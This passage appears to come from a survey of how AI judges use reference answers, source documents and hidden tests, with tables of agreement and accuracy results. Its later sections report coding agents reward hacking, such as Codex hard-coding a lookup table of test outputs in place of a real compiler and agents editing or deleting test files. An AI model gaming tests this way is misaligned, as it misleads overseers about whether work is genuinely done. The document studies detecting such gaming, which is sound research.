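| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The human reference raised kappa by an average of 0.44 on questions the judge had missed and 0.17 on questions it had answered correctly. The larger gain on missed questions was predicted, but the reference also helped where the judge could find the answer itself. This may be partly due to the effect Zheng and colleagues described, in which the answer under review misleads a judge that can solve the problem. A judge may also have got a question right by luck. The two averages are only roughly comparable,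 since kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which probably differs between the two sets of questions.

An overall score can hide a judge's weakness on questions it cannot answer itself. Without a reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.48 across all questions, many of which it could answer. On the questions it could not answer, its kappa was 0.21 ± 0.12, only somewhat better than chance. A benchmark with mostly easy questions would therefore make a judge without a reference look more dependable than it is on hard questions, where a developer is most likely to need it.

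Extra effort by the judge also helped mainly on questions it could already answer. In pairwise comparisons, using its own answer as a reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had missed. The human reference raised kappa to 0.80 on the missed questions.

Krumdick and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from the reference being correct or from something else about it, such as being written by a person. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, they compared five conditions:

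| Reference shown to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written and correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the human reference and the confirmed GPT-4o answer was not statistically significant. This matters because checking a model's draft usually takes less time than writing a solution. The random reference made little difference. Judges did far worse with the wrong reference than with none, because they rejected right answers that disagreed with it. In a few cases, a judge detected the error and overruled the reference.

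How much ability a judge still needs once it has the answer depends on what it has to compare. The word-problem checker in *Tulu 3* didn't need a language model because it only had to compare numbers, but comparing two worked solutions to a finance problem takes ability that a reference doesn't supply. Krumdick and colleagues tried replacing the judge with simple measures that picked whichever of two responses was more similar to the human reference. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, reached a kappa of 0.26. The best of three embedding models, which compare texts by approximate meaning, reached 0.38. The weakest language model given the same references reached 0.50, and the strongest reached 0.87.

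The design favours the informed judges because the analysts also saw the human reference when they labelled the responses. An error in a reference could have led the analysts and the informed judge to the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement. This probably explains little of the effect, since the experts verified each finance answer at least twice. The focus on business and finance is a more serious limit on how far the exact figures generalise.

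### Source documents and reference summaries

A reference answer works well for a finance question with one correct result, but many tasks have many acceptable outputs, and a reference shows only one. Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho (October 2026) tested both situations with more recent judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). On seven public benchmarks, they varied what the judge saw while keeping the judge, the prompt and the scoring fixed.

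In most of their experiments, the extra material was the source document that an output had to respect. This is not strictly privileged information, because the policy being judged usually had the document too. Giving it to the judge only removed the judge's disadvantage. The experiments can still show how much capability access to the document can replace.

On RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, weaker judges with the source outperformed stronger judges without it. On LLM-AggreFact, having the source raised each of the three judges' balanced accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while the judges differed from each other by only about 2 points, whether or not they had it.

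The judges needed only a small part of the source to find most of the errors. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. But it also raised more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36, and the result failed the criterion the team had set beforehand. When the team removed those sentences and kept the other 89%, false alarms nearly tripled. Giving the judge the full source and asking it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss of recall.

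Having the right document did not always help much. On HaluEval's long-document summaries, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. The source contained the answer, but the judge could use little of that information, presumably because there was so much text.

A correct reference clearly hurt the judge's performance on news summaries. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRANK, a dataset in which people had marked each summary sentence as factual or not. They gave the model different combinations of the original article and a human-written summary of it.

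| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| Article | 76.9% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

When the judge had the reference as well as the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated the reference as a list of everything a summary may contain. It flagged sentences as unsupported if the reference left out what they reported, even though the article supported them. The judge may also have relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article. Two further runs showed the same pattern, but both used the same judge and collection.

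A reference answer helped on HaluEval's question-answering task, where each question has one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with neither the reference nor the source passage, 85.2% with the passage and 91.9% with the reference. Some of the reference's advantage over the passage is mechanical, because a right answer repeats the reference and so is easy to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%). Together, the two tasks suggest that a reference can replace capability only if it determines which answers are right.

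Irrelevant material could also do harm. When the team gave the judge source passages from another question, false accusations on RAGTruth rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw no such harm from random references, perhaps because their judge was looking for something different. A judge can easily see that a solution to another finance problem is irrelevant, but a judge looking for unsupported claims will find that an unrelated passage supports none of the answer's claims.

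Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its work in response to the judge's complaints, then checked the result with a program. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, the initial outputs met 84% of the constraints. Feedback reduced this to 70% when the judge had not seen the instructions and raised it to 88% when it had, only slightly better than the 87% from just telling the system to revise.

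On school mathematics problems, a check against the answer key raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Feedback from Haiku, which saw the problem but not the key, raised it by 5.7 points, while feedback from Gemini, given the same information, lowered it by 2. The intervals around the two gains overlap and the Haiku runs were exploratory, but Haiku may have done better because its feedback could locate an error, whereas the check could only show that the answer was wrong. A judge given only the final answer can use it to tell whether a solution is right, but still has to be capable enough to find the error.

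Most of the paper's 81 tested predictions missed their criteria, but for 50 of the 81 the result was in the predicted direction. The team recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm that the predictions came before the results.

### A reference in another language

In both of these studies, an uninformed judge struggled mainly because it lacked a fact or couldn't solve the problem. Sutawika and colleagues used an English reference to help with a different weakness, the judge's poor grasp of the language in which the policy was reasoning. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

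To measure the effect, they sorted solutions from their partly trained policy by whether the final answer was right. They then recombined parts of these solutions, for example by attaching a right final answer to reasoning that had led to a wrong one. The judge had to pick the better of two solutions, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Better solution | Worse solution | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without reference |
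|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right answer | Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Right reasoning, right answer | Wrong reasoning, right answer | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer | Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The reference helped in the ordinary case and when both final answers were wrong. When both were wrong, the judge without the reference did slightly worse than chance. But when both final answers were right and only the reasoning differed, the judge did about 4 points worse with the reference. It may have checked the reasoning less carefully once both answers matched the reference. The labels are also imperfect, because they count reasoning as right if it originally led to a right answer, which flawed reasoning can also do.

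The informed judge was 9 points better than the uninformed one, but the policy trained with it was only about 1 point better, averaging 64.6% accuracy on four benchmarks compared with 63.5%. It scored 3.2 points higher on one mathematics benchmark and 1 point lower on a test of general knowledge. The training reward also included a direct check of the final answer, which may have reduced the benefit of giving the judge a reference.

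### Is there an exchange rate?

The exchange rate between information and capability is how much more capable a judge without the information must be to match one that has it. The single-grading results in *No Free Labels* give only a lower limit on this rate. No judge without the human reference reached the 0.63 that Qwen 2.5 7B reached with it, so the reference was worth more than the step from Qwen to GPT-4o. When judges compared pairs of answers, the same reference was worth roughly that step, raising Qwen to a level between GPT-4o with no reference and GPT-4o with its own answer. Both formats used the same judges, questions and references, so changing the format was enough to change the rate.

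It makes little sense to calculate a rate on LLM-AggreFact. Giving the judge the source added 20 points and using the best judge added about 2, but a rate of ten to one would assume that each further improvement in the judge adds another 2 points. Nothing in the data suggests this, and by the data-processing inequality, no improvement could let a judge detect errors that are visible only in a source it doesn't have. On FRANK, the reference summaries made the judge worse when it also had the article, so no amount of added capability is equivalent to them.

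An exchange rate also requires information and capability to be substitutes, so that a judge with more of one needs less of the other. That was true in single grading, where the human reference reduced the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.23 to 0.05. In pairwise grading, the difference only fell from 0.30 to 0.29. Position bias may have contributed, since a judge's verdict counted as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places, and a reference may not correct that bias. On RAGTruth, access to the source widened the range of the three judges' F1 scores from about 0.03 to 0.14. Ability mattered more with the source because the judges differed in how well they could use it.

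This lack of a general rate is to be expected from the definition of usable information. The value of a reference Z is I_𝒱(Z → Y | B), which depends on the rules the judge can apply (𝒱) and on what it has already been given (B). Changing the judge changes 𝒱, and adding the source article changes B. The same reference can therefore help one judge a great deal and another not at all, even if neither misuses it.

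Costs are easier to compare than capability. A developer pays for a reference once per question, but pays for a stronger judge on every verdict. An hour of an expert's time is expensive if the judge will use the resulting reference only six times, as in *No Free Labels*, but cheap if it will use it thousands of times. This favours references for questions that developers reuse often, provided each has a definitive answer.

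Any measured rate also goes out of date as judges improve. A newer judge that can solve most of the 2025 finance questions will gain less from their references than GPT-4o did. References for the questions it still misses could help as much as before, but they will be harder to produce because fewer people can solve those questions or check a proposed solution.

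## When does a judge with the answer still judge wrongly?

Wrong references misled the judges in *No Free Labels*, and correct but incomplete ones misled the judge of news summaries on FRANK. A judge can also fail to follow a reference that settles the question.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. They took about 3,450 questions from four collections: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). For each question, they replaced the reference with a wrong one and prepared two sentence-long answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The judge's task was to grade against whatever reference it was given, so after the swap it should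 have accepted the second answer and rejected the first.

In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as a different person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made up of. With the original references, nearly all of the 13 judges were over 90% accurate on most collections. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of them lost after the swap.

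| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23.7 | 3.4 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, thinking | 14.6 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
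| Qwen 3 30B, thinking | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The judges failed in different ways. With randomly swapped references on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and rejected 85.5% of those that matched the original, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 77% of the answers that matched the original, although they contradicted the swapped reference. GPT-4o's errors were therefore mostly false negatives, while Qwen also produced many false positives.

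Several other results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the drop. When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that matched the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference. Replacing a person with someone famous caused larger drops than replacing them with someone obscure. Questions about fast-changing facts caused smaller drops than questions about stable ones, presumably because the judges were less confident about the answers.

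The paper concludes that greater capacity does not solve the problem. This holds for the ordinary Qwen models, where the larger ones often lost more. But the results differ for the thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. On SciQ, size or thinking alone helped little, though the 30B thinking model, which had both, lost far less than the other three Qwen 3 models. GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, lost less than 3 points on each of the four collections.

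Changes to the prompt, all tested on GPT-4o, helped less. Telling it to decide solely by the reference reduced its loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. With worked examples of swapped references, the loss was 49.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, and a majority vote over several such attempts did about as badly. In one case, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the enemy was Shere Khan, so the reference and the answer were both wrong. But step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss on plausible swaps in all four collections, and on random swaps in PopQA.

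Real answer keys seldom contain anything as implausible as Bing Russell, so the plausible swaps are a better guide to practice. GPT-4o still lost 8 to 22 points on those. The replacements were also false, so a judge that overruled them was factually correct and had only failed to follow its instructions. Overruling the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is outdated or mistaken. For short answers, a program like the one in *Tulu 3* avoids the problem because it only compares strings. For longer answers, Lee and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training judges on examples where the correct verdict contradicts the one the judge would otherwise give.

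### Errors in the answer key

A judge that always follows the reference would do perfectly on the swapped references, but it would also repeat every error in a real answer key. Keys to difficult questions can contain many errors even when experts write them. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of these errors were real. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported a corrected release, dated 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

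According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The changes affected problem statements as well as the procedures for checking answers, so it does not follow that 42% of the answers were wrong. But a faulty statement can have the same effect as a wrong answer, because a policy that correctly solves the problem as written may not get the answer its author had in mind. Digital Applied's blog article *FrontierMath v2* (2026) says that all scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Scores would rise if right answers had been marked wrong under the old key, but removing unsolvable problems would also raise them.

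Even a much lower error rate matters when the policy is good. Suppose a policy is right on 95% of 10,000 questions, and the key is wrong on 5%, independently of the policy's errors. Suppose also that when both are wrong, their answers differ.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 9,025 accepted | 475 rejected |
| Policy wrong | 475 rejected | 25 rejected |

The judge rejects 975 answers, of which 475 (49%) are right. Someone reading the rejected answers to find the policy's weaknesses would spend about half their time on mistakes in the key.

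In general, if the policy is right with probability p and the key is wrong with probability e, the share of rejected answers that are actually right is

pe / (1 − p(1 − e)).

With e fixed at 5%, the share grows quickly as the policy improves:

| Policy's true accuracy | Score against the key | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
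| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The same key can be accurate enough to judge an average policy but too inaccurate to judge a strong one. Once a policy makes fewer errors than the people who wrote the key, a disagreement between the policy and the key is more likely to come from an error in the key. Under these assumptions, a perfect policy would score 95%. A policy that scored higher must have reproduced some of the key's errors, either by making the same mistakes or by having seen the key.

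The weakest assumption here is that the key's errors are independent of the policy's. People who write answer keys probably make more mistakes on hard problems, which the policy is also more likely to get wrong. The key's errors then cause a smaller share of the rejections than they would under independence, and none if the policy is wrong wherever the key is. It is worse when the policy and the key give the same wrong answer, because the judge accepts it and nobody has a reason to check again.

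Strong policies do make errors in a key easier to find. In the example, checking the 975 rejected answers would uncover all 500 errors in the key, whereas a policy that is right half the time would leave 5,250 to check. But checking only rejected answers can miss errors that the policy shares, and the checker must decide whether the policy or the key is right. On a problem like FrontierMath's, that can take an expert hours or require an AI reviewer about as capable as the policy. A judge with the key can skip this work only if someone else has already done it correctly.

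### One acceptable answer among many

A correct reference can mislead a judge if other answers would be equally good. For example, if the task is to end a story about a two-year-old eating an apple, the reference might have the child choke, while another answer has him drop the apple. The second ending differs from the reference in plot, wording and tone, but those differences don't make it worse. Comparing an answer with the reference therefore measures both how good the answer is and how close it is to one writer's choice.

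*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on four writing tasks. It compared a GPT-4 judge's scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings agree (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The tasks below are ordered by how similar the responses were to the human reference, with higher numbers meaning more similar.

| Task | Similarity to human reference | No reference | Human reference | Revised response as reference |
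|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Describing data in words | 59 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Summarisation | 24 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Human references helped judges with translation, where good responses tend to resemble each other, but hurt with stories, where they don't. The harm was greater with a weaker judge. Human references lowered the correlation on stories from 0.26 to 0.09 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Zhang and colleagues had trained for judging.

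The last column shows their remedy, which makes a new reference for each response:

1. A language model (the reviser) receives the instruction, the response and the quality to be judged, and rewrites the response to improve it.
2. The judge compares the original response with the rewritten one.

If the rewrite changes little, the response was already good. A response about dropped apples now gets compared with a better story about dropped apples. When the judge chooses between two responses, the reviser rewrites one, picked at random, and uses the other as guidance.

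On three benchmarks of general instructions, a GPT-4 judge agreed with human preferences 74.9% of the time without a reference, 76.4% with GPT-4's own answer as the reference and 78.1% with a revised response. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a majority vote over three judgments without a reference did worse on all three benchmarks than one judgment with a revised response. But on LLMBar, which tests precise instruction-following and usually has one best response, GPT-4's own answer worked slightly better as the reference (79.9%) than a revised response (79.0%).

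The quality of the revised response depends on the reviser. With Llama as its own reviser, the trained Llama judge averaged 65.9%, and with GPT-4 as the reviser it averaged 70.4%. If the reviser overlooks an error in a response, the error stays in the reference, and the judge will find that the response and the reference agree. Another risk is that the reviser can effectively choose the winner, as in one of the paper's examples. The instruction was to assign "Happy, Joyful" to the correct word group, one response was "Happy -> Emotions", and the other was "Emotions". The reviser produced "Emotions", identical to the second response, and the judge correctly preferred the second.

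A revised response also adds no outside information. An ordinary reference can be right where the judge and the policy are both wrong, because somebody else produced it. If an agent falsely reports that it cancelled an order, revising the report would improve the writing but leave the claim false. The method is therefore suitable for judging style, coherence or completeness, but of little use for checking facts that the reviser cannot know.

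Using several references keeps the outside information but may not help much. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two responses once per reference, then took the majority vote. Going from one reference to five raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3%. Prompts that showed three references at once did worse than the best single-reference prompt. Different language models wrote the references, which may have been too similar to represent the range of good answers.

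### Telling the judge what the reference is for

Shi and colleagues mainly tested how a judge's instructions affect its use of a reference. Their judges were 11 open models, most from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges chose between two responses in 1,385 human-labelled cases from five collections. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
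|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (earlier work) | None | 72.3% |
| LLMBar | The judge's own answer | 73.3% |
| LLMBar | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| HREF (earlier work) | None | 72.5% |
| HREF | GPT-4o's answer | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues' | None | 73.7% |
| Shi and colleagues', match the reference | GPT-4o's answer | 77.7% |
| Shi and colleagues', detailed guidance | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

Adding GPT-4o's answer to the two earlier prompts gained only about 2 points. With the LLMBar prompt, it gained just 0.7 points more than an answer the judge wrote itself, so the judges made little use of the stronger model's answer. The detailed prompt describes the reference as an example of a successful response. It tells the judge to check facts against the reference, work out how it satisfies the instruction, compare each response with it on that basis, and penalize extra material. Judges scored 6.8 points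 higher with this prompt than with the LLMBar prompt and no reference. Some of that gain came from better instructions in general. Compared with the team's own prompt without a reference, the gain was 5.4 points.

The weakest judges gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% between the team's two prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. This fits the prediction that a reference helps a judge less if it could have worked out the answer without one. GPT-4o improved from 86.8% to 88.4% on one difficult collection after a human expert corrected some of the references it had written. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert corrected 23 references in cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the corrections could not have lowered its accuracy.

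The guidance may also suit these collections better than others. Shi and colleagues excluded brainstorming and open questions from one of the five collections because they were more subjective. An instruction to penalise anything the reference doesn't contain makes sense when the task calls for a brief, exact response, but not for summaries like FRANK's. A developer therefore has to know how much a good answer can differ from the reference before telling the judge how strictly to apply it.

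### The ability needed to use a reference

A judge with a reference answer has to compare the response to it, decide which differences matter, and give the verdict that the comparison supports, even when the judge's own answer would have differed from the reference.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. After controlling for whether the answer under review was right, it found only a weak correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging someone else's answer to it. When each judge answered the question first and used that answer as a reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average. This agrees with *No Free Labels*, where a judge's own answer helped it mainly on questions it could already answer.

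When answers are short and definite, a judge's ability to compare them with a reference does not have to improve as the policy does. Recognising that two numbers are equal is no harder when the problem is harder, and GPT-5's small losses on swapped references suggest that newer judges can follow a reference they would not have written. But a judge needs some understanding of the problem to find an error in the reference, or to decide whether an unexpected answer is as good as the reference. As policies improve, more of their disagreements with a fixed reference will be of these kinds, and a judge will need more of the ability that the reference was meant to replace.

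## What do hidden tests catch, and what do they miss?

A judge with a reference answer has to compare two pieces of text. With hidden tests, the judge instead runs the submitted program and checks what it does. Two correct programs can look completely different and pass the same tests, so a simple script can judge the work of a highly skilled programmer. But the script is only as reliable as its tests, which cover a small sample of the situations the program has to handle.

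### The gap between visible and hidden tests

A coding agent usually has some tests to work with. It writes code, runs these visible tests and revises the code until they pass. The judge then runs a separate hidden set on the finished program. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of each set that the program passes, the gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

For example, the task might be to write a sorting function, and the visible tests might be 20 lists. A correct sorting function will also sort the 20 other lists in the hidden tests, so the gap between its visible and hidden scores is zero. An agent could instead store the 20 correct outputs in a table and look them up. That program passes every visible test and fails nearly every hidden one, so this kind of reward hacking produces a gap close to 100 points.

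This reasoning requires hidden tests that check only what the task description calls for, since otherwise a program that does what the description asks would fail them too. The gap also means little when the visible score is low. For example, a program that doesn't run fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

### How many tests are enough?

If a program is wrong on a share q of all inputs, and each test draws an input independently at random, the program passes all n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for three error rates.

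| Program is wrong on | Passes 3 tests | Passes 20 tests | Passes 105 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 73% | 12% | 0.002% |
| 2% of inputs | 94% | 67% | 12% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Three tests rarely expose a program that is wrong on 2% of inputs, and 105 tests still miss it about one time in eight. If a program is wrong on a fraction q of inputs, a 95% chance of catching it requires about 3/q tests, which is 150 for an error rate of 2% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

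Real errors break the independence assumption because they cluster in unusual inputs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow program that adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root by walking each path one edge at a time. Randomly generated trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program takes about a million steps and finishes in time. If the tree is a single long chain, it takes about 5 billion steps and times out. Testing the program on thousands more random trees would not expose this problem.

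Every test in a suite can also miss the same kind of error. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed all of the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs that developers use to check production compilers. It passed only 83.3% of a different set of hidden tests. In nearly all the failures, it compiled an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so adding more tests of the same kind would not have revealed these errors.

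### Features that work alone but not together

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The task description requires the combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

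Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests clearly distinguished the models. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, but no model's average gap was zero. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under each of three procedures for choosing which draft to develop further.

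Gaps were also larger on longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21). One plausible reason for the trend is that the number of feature pairs grows faster than the number of features. Ten features can combine in 45 pairs and 100 features in 4,950, so tests of single features cover a smaller share of what can go wrong as programs grow.

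Some of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from cheating. On the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected drafts by their visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler.

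Such deliberate exploits were rare, though. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but much of it comes from agents failing to write correct programs. Weaker models may have larger gaps because they have more trouble combining features. The judge should reject the program in either case, but a developer can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether an agent cheats.

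Showing agents tests of feature combinations had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Where the gap didn't shrink, the agent probably lacked the ability to make the features work together, which more visible tests could not supply.

### Hidden tests compared with a judge that reads the code

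A capable judge might be able to find cheating by reading the program, without hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared the two methods on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The agents, all running models from 2025, could see and edit both the test file and the script that ran it. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

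They compared three ways of detecting cheating, and people reviewed the flagged submissions:

- The hidden tests flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test.
- An edit detector flagged any agent that changed or deleted the test files.
- A language model judge read the problem and the final program, without seeing any tests.

Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the hidden tests flagged 14 submissions. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristics that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every test because the test suite covered the problem poorly. The hidden tests were chosen at random from that suite, so they had the same gaps in coverage as the visible ones.

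The edit detector flagged only Gemini's runs. In most of them, Gemini had deleted the test script after finishing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up. In another, it changed the script, but its solution also passed with the original.

The language model judge did best. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. The comparison between judges included only 12 cases of cheating. People also didn't review most of the unflagged submissions, so the study would not count cheating that every method missed.

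These results suggest that hidden tests add little when the aim is to detect cheating in short programs. A table of stored answers is easy to recognise in the code, so a good reader already has most of the information the tests would provide. But the judge was looking for cheating, so the results don't show whether hidden tests would help it find honest mistakes.

Hidden tests can be far more useful for judging whether a program is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. After each request, they checked the work with hidden tests taken from those the projects' developers had written. They then asked ten recent models to review finished work without these tests. The models saw both correct and wrong implementations of the same requests, and could run the code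 and write their own tests.

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 58%. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones, so it did little better than chance. The cases were difficult because the agents had already submitted all of this work as finished. The hidden tests defined which implementations were correct, so the experiment could not show whether the tests themselves were wrong. Still, even the strongest reviewers could not reproduce most of the information in the tests by studying the code.

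### What agents gain from seeing tests

Hiding tests also has a drawback, because visible tests help agents do the work. Cuadron and Gupta measured this in an experiment where an agent worked on the same request starting from either its own earlier code or the human developers' code. Both codebases had passed the tests for all the earlier requests. In one version of the experiment, the project included the developers' tests for those earlier requests, and in the other it didn't. The tests for the new request stayed hidden in both versions.

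Visible tests raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points from either starting point for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean data from both versions. Across four models, the gap between the two starting points changed by between −0.4 and +1.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

Cuadron and Gupta attribute the improvement to two kinds of help. The tests warned agents when a change broke existing behaviour, and they revealed names and conventions that later requests assumed. Each kind helped as much when an agent had written the earlier code as when a human had. A comparison of agent-written and human-written code can therefore use either version, but both scores should come from the same one.

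### Tests that accept wrong programs

Even carefully prepared test suites accept many wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined submissions to AtCoder, a programming contest site, and confirmed that the official tests had accepted 589 faulty programs across 74 of 106 problems.

Tests from real software projects are also weak because developers usually write them to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish it from every faulty alternative (*SWE-ABS*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from Python projects, relies on such tests. In each task, an agent must write a patch, or code change, that resolves a reported issue. The developers' own fix serves as the reference patch.

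For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*) had Claude models try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. He then ran each passing patch alongside the reference patch to compare their behavior.

| Model writing the patches | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differed on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|
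| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |

Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks (28.6%), but checking each patch against the reference showed that on three of them its only passing patches were the genuine fix. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, a wrong patch passed the tests for between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks.

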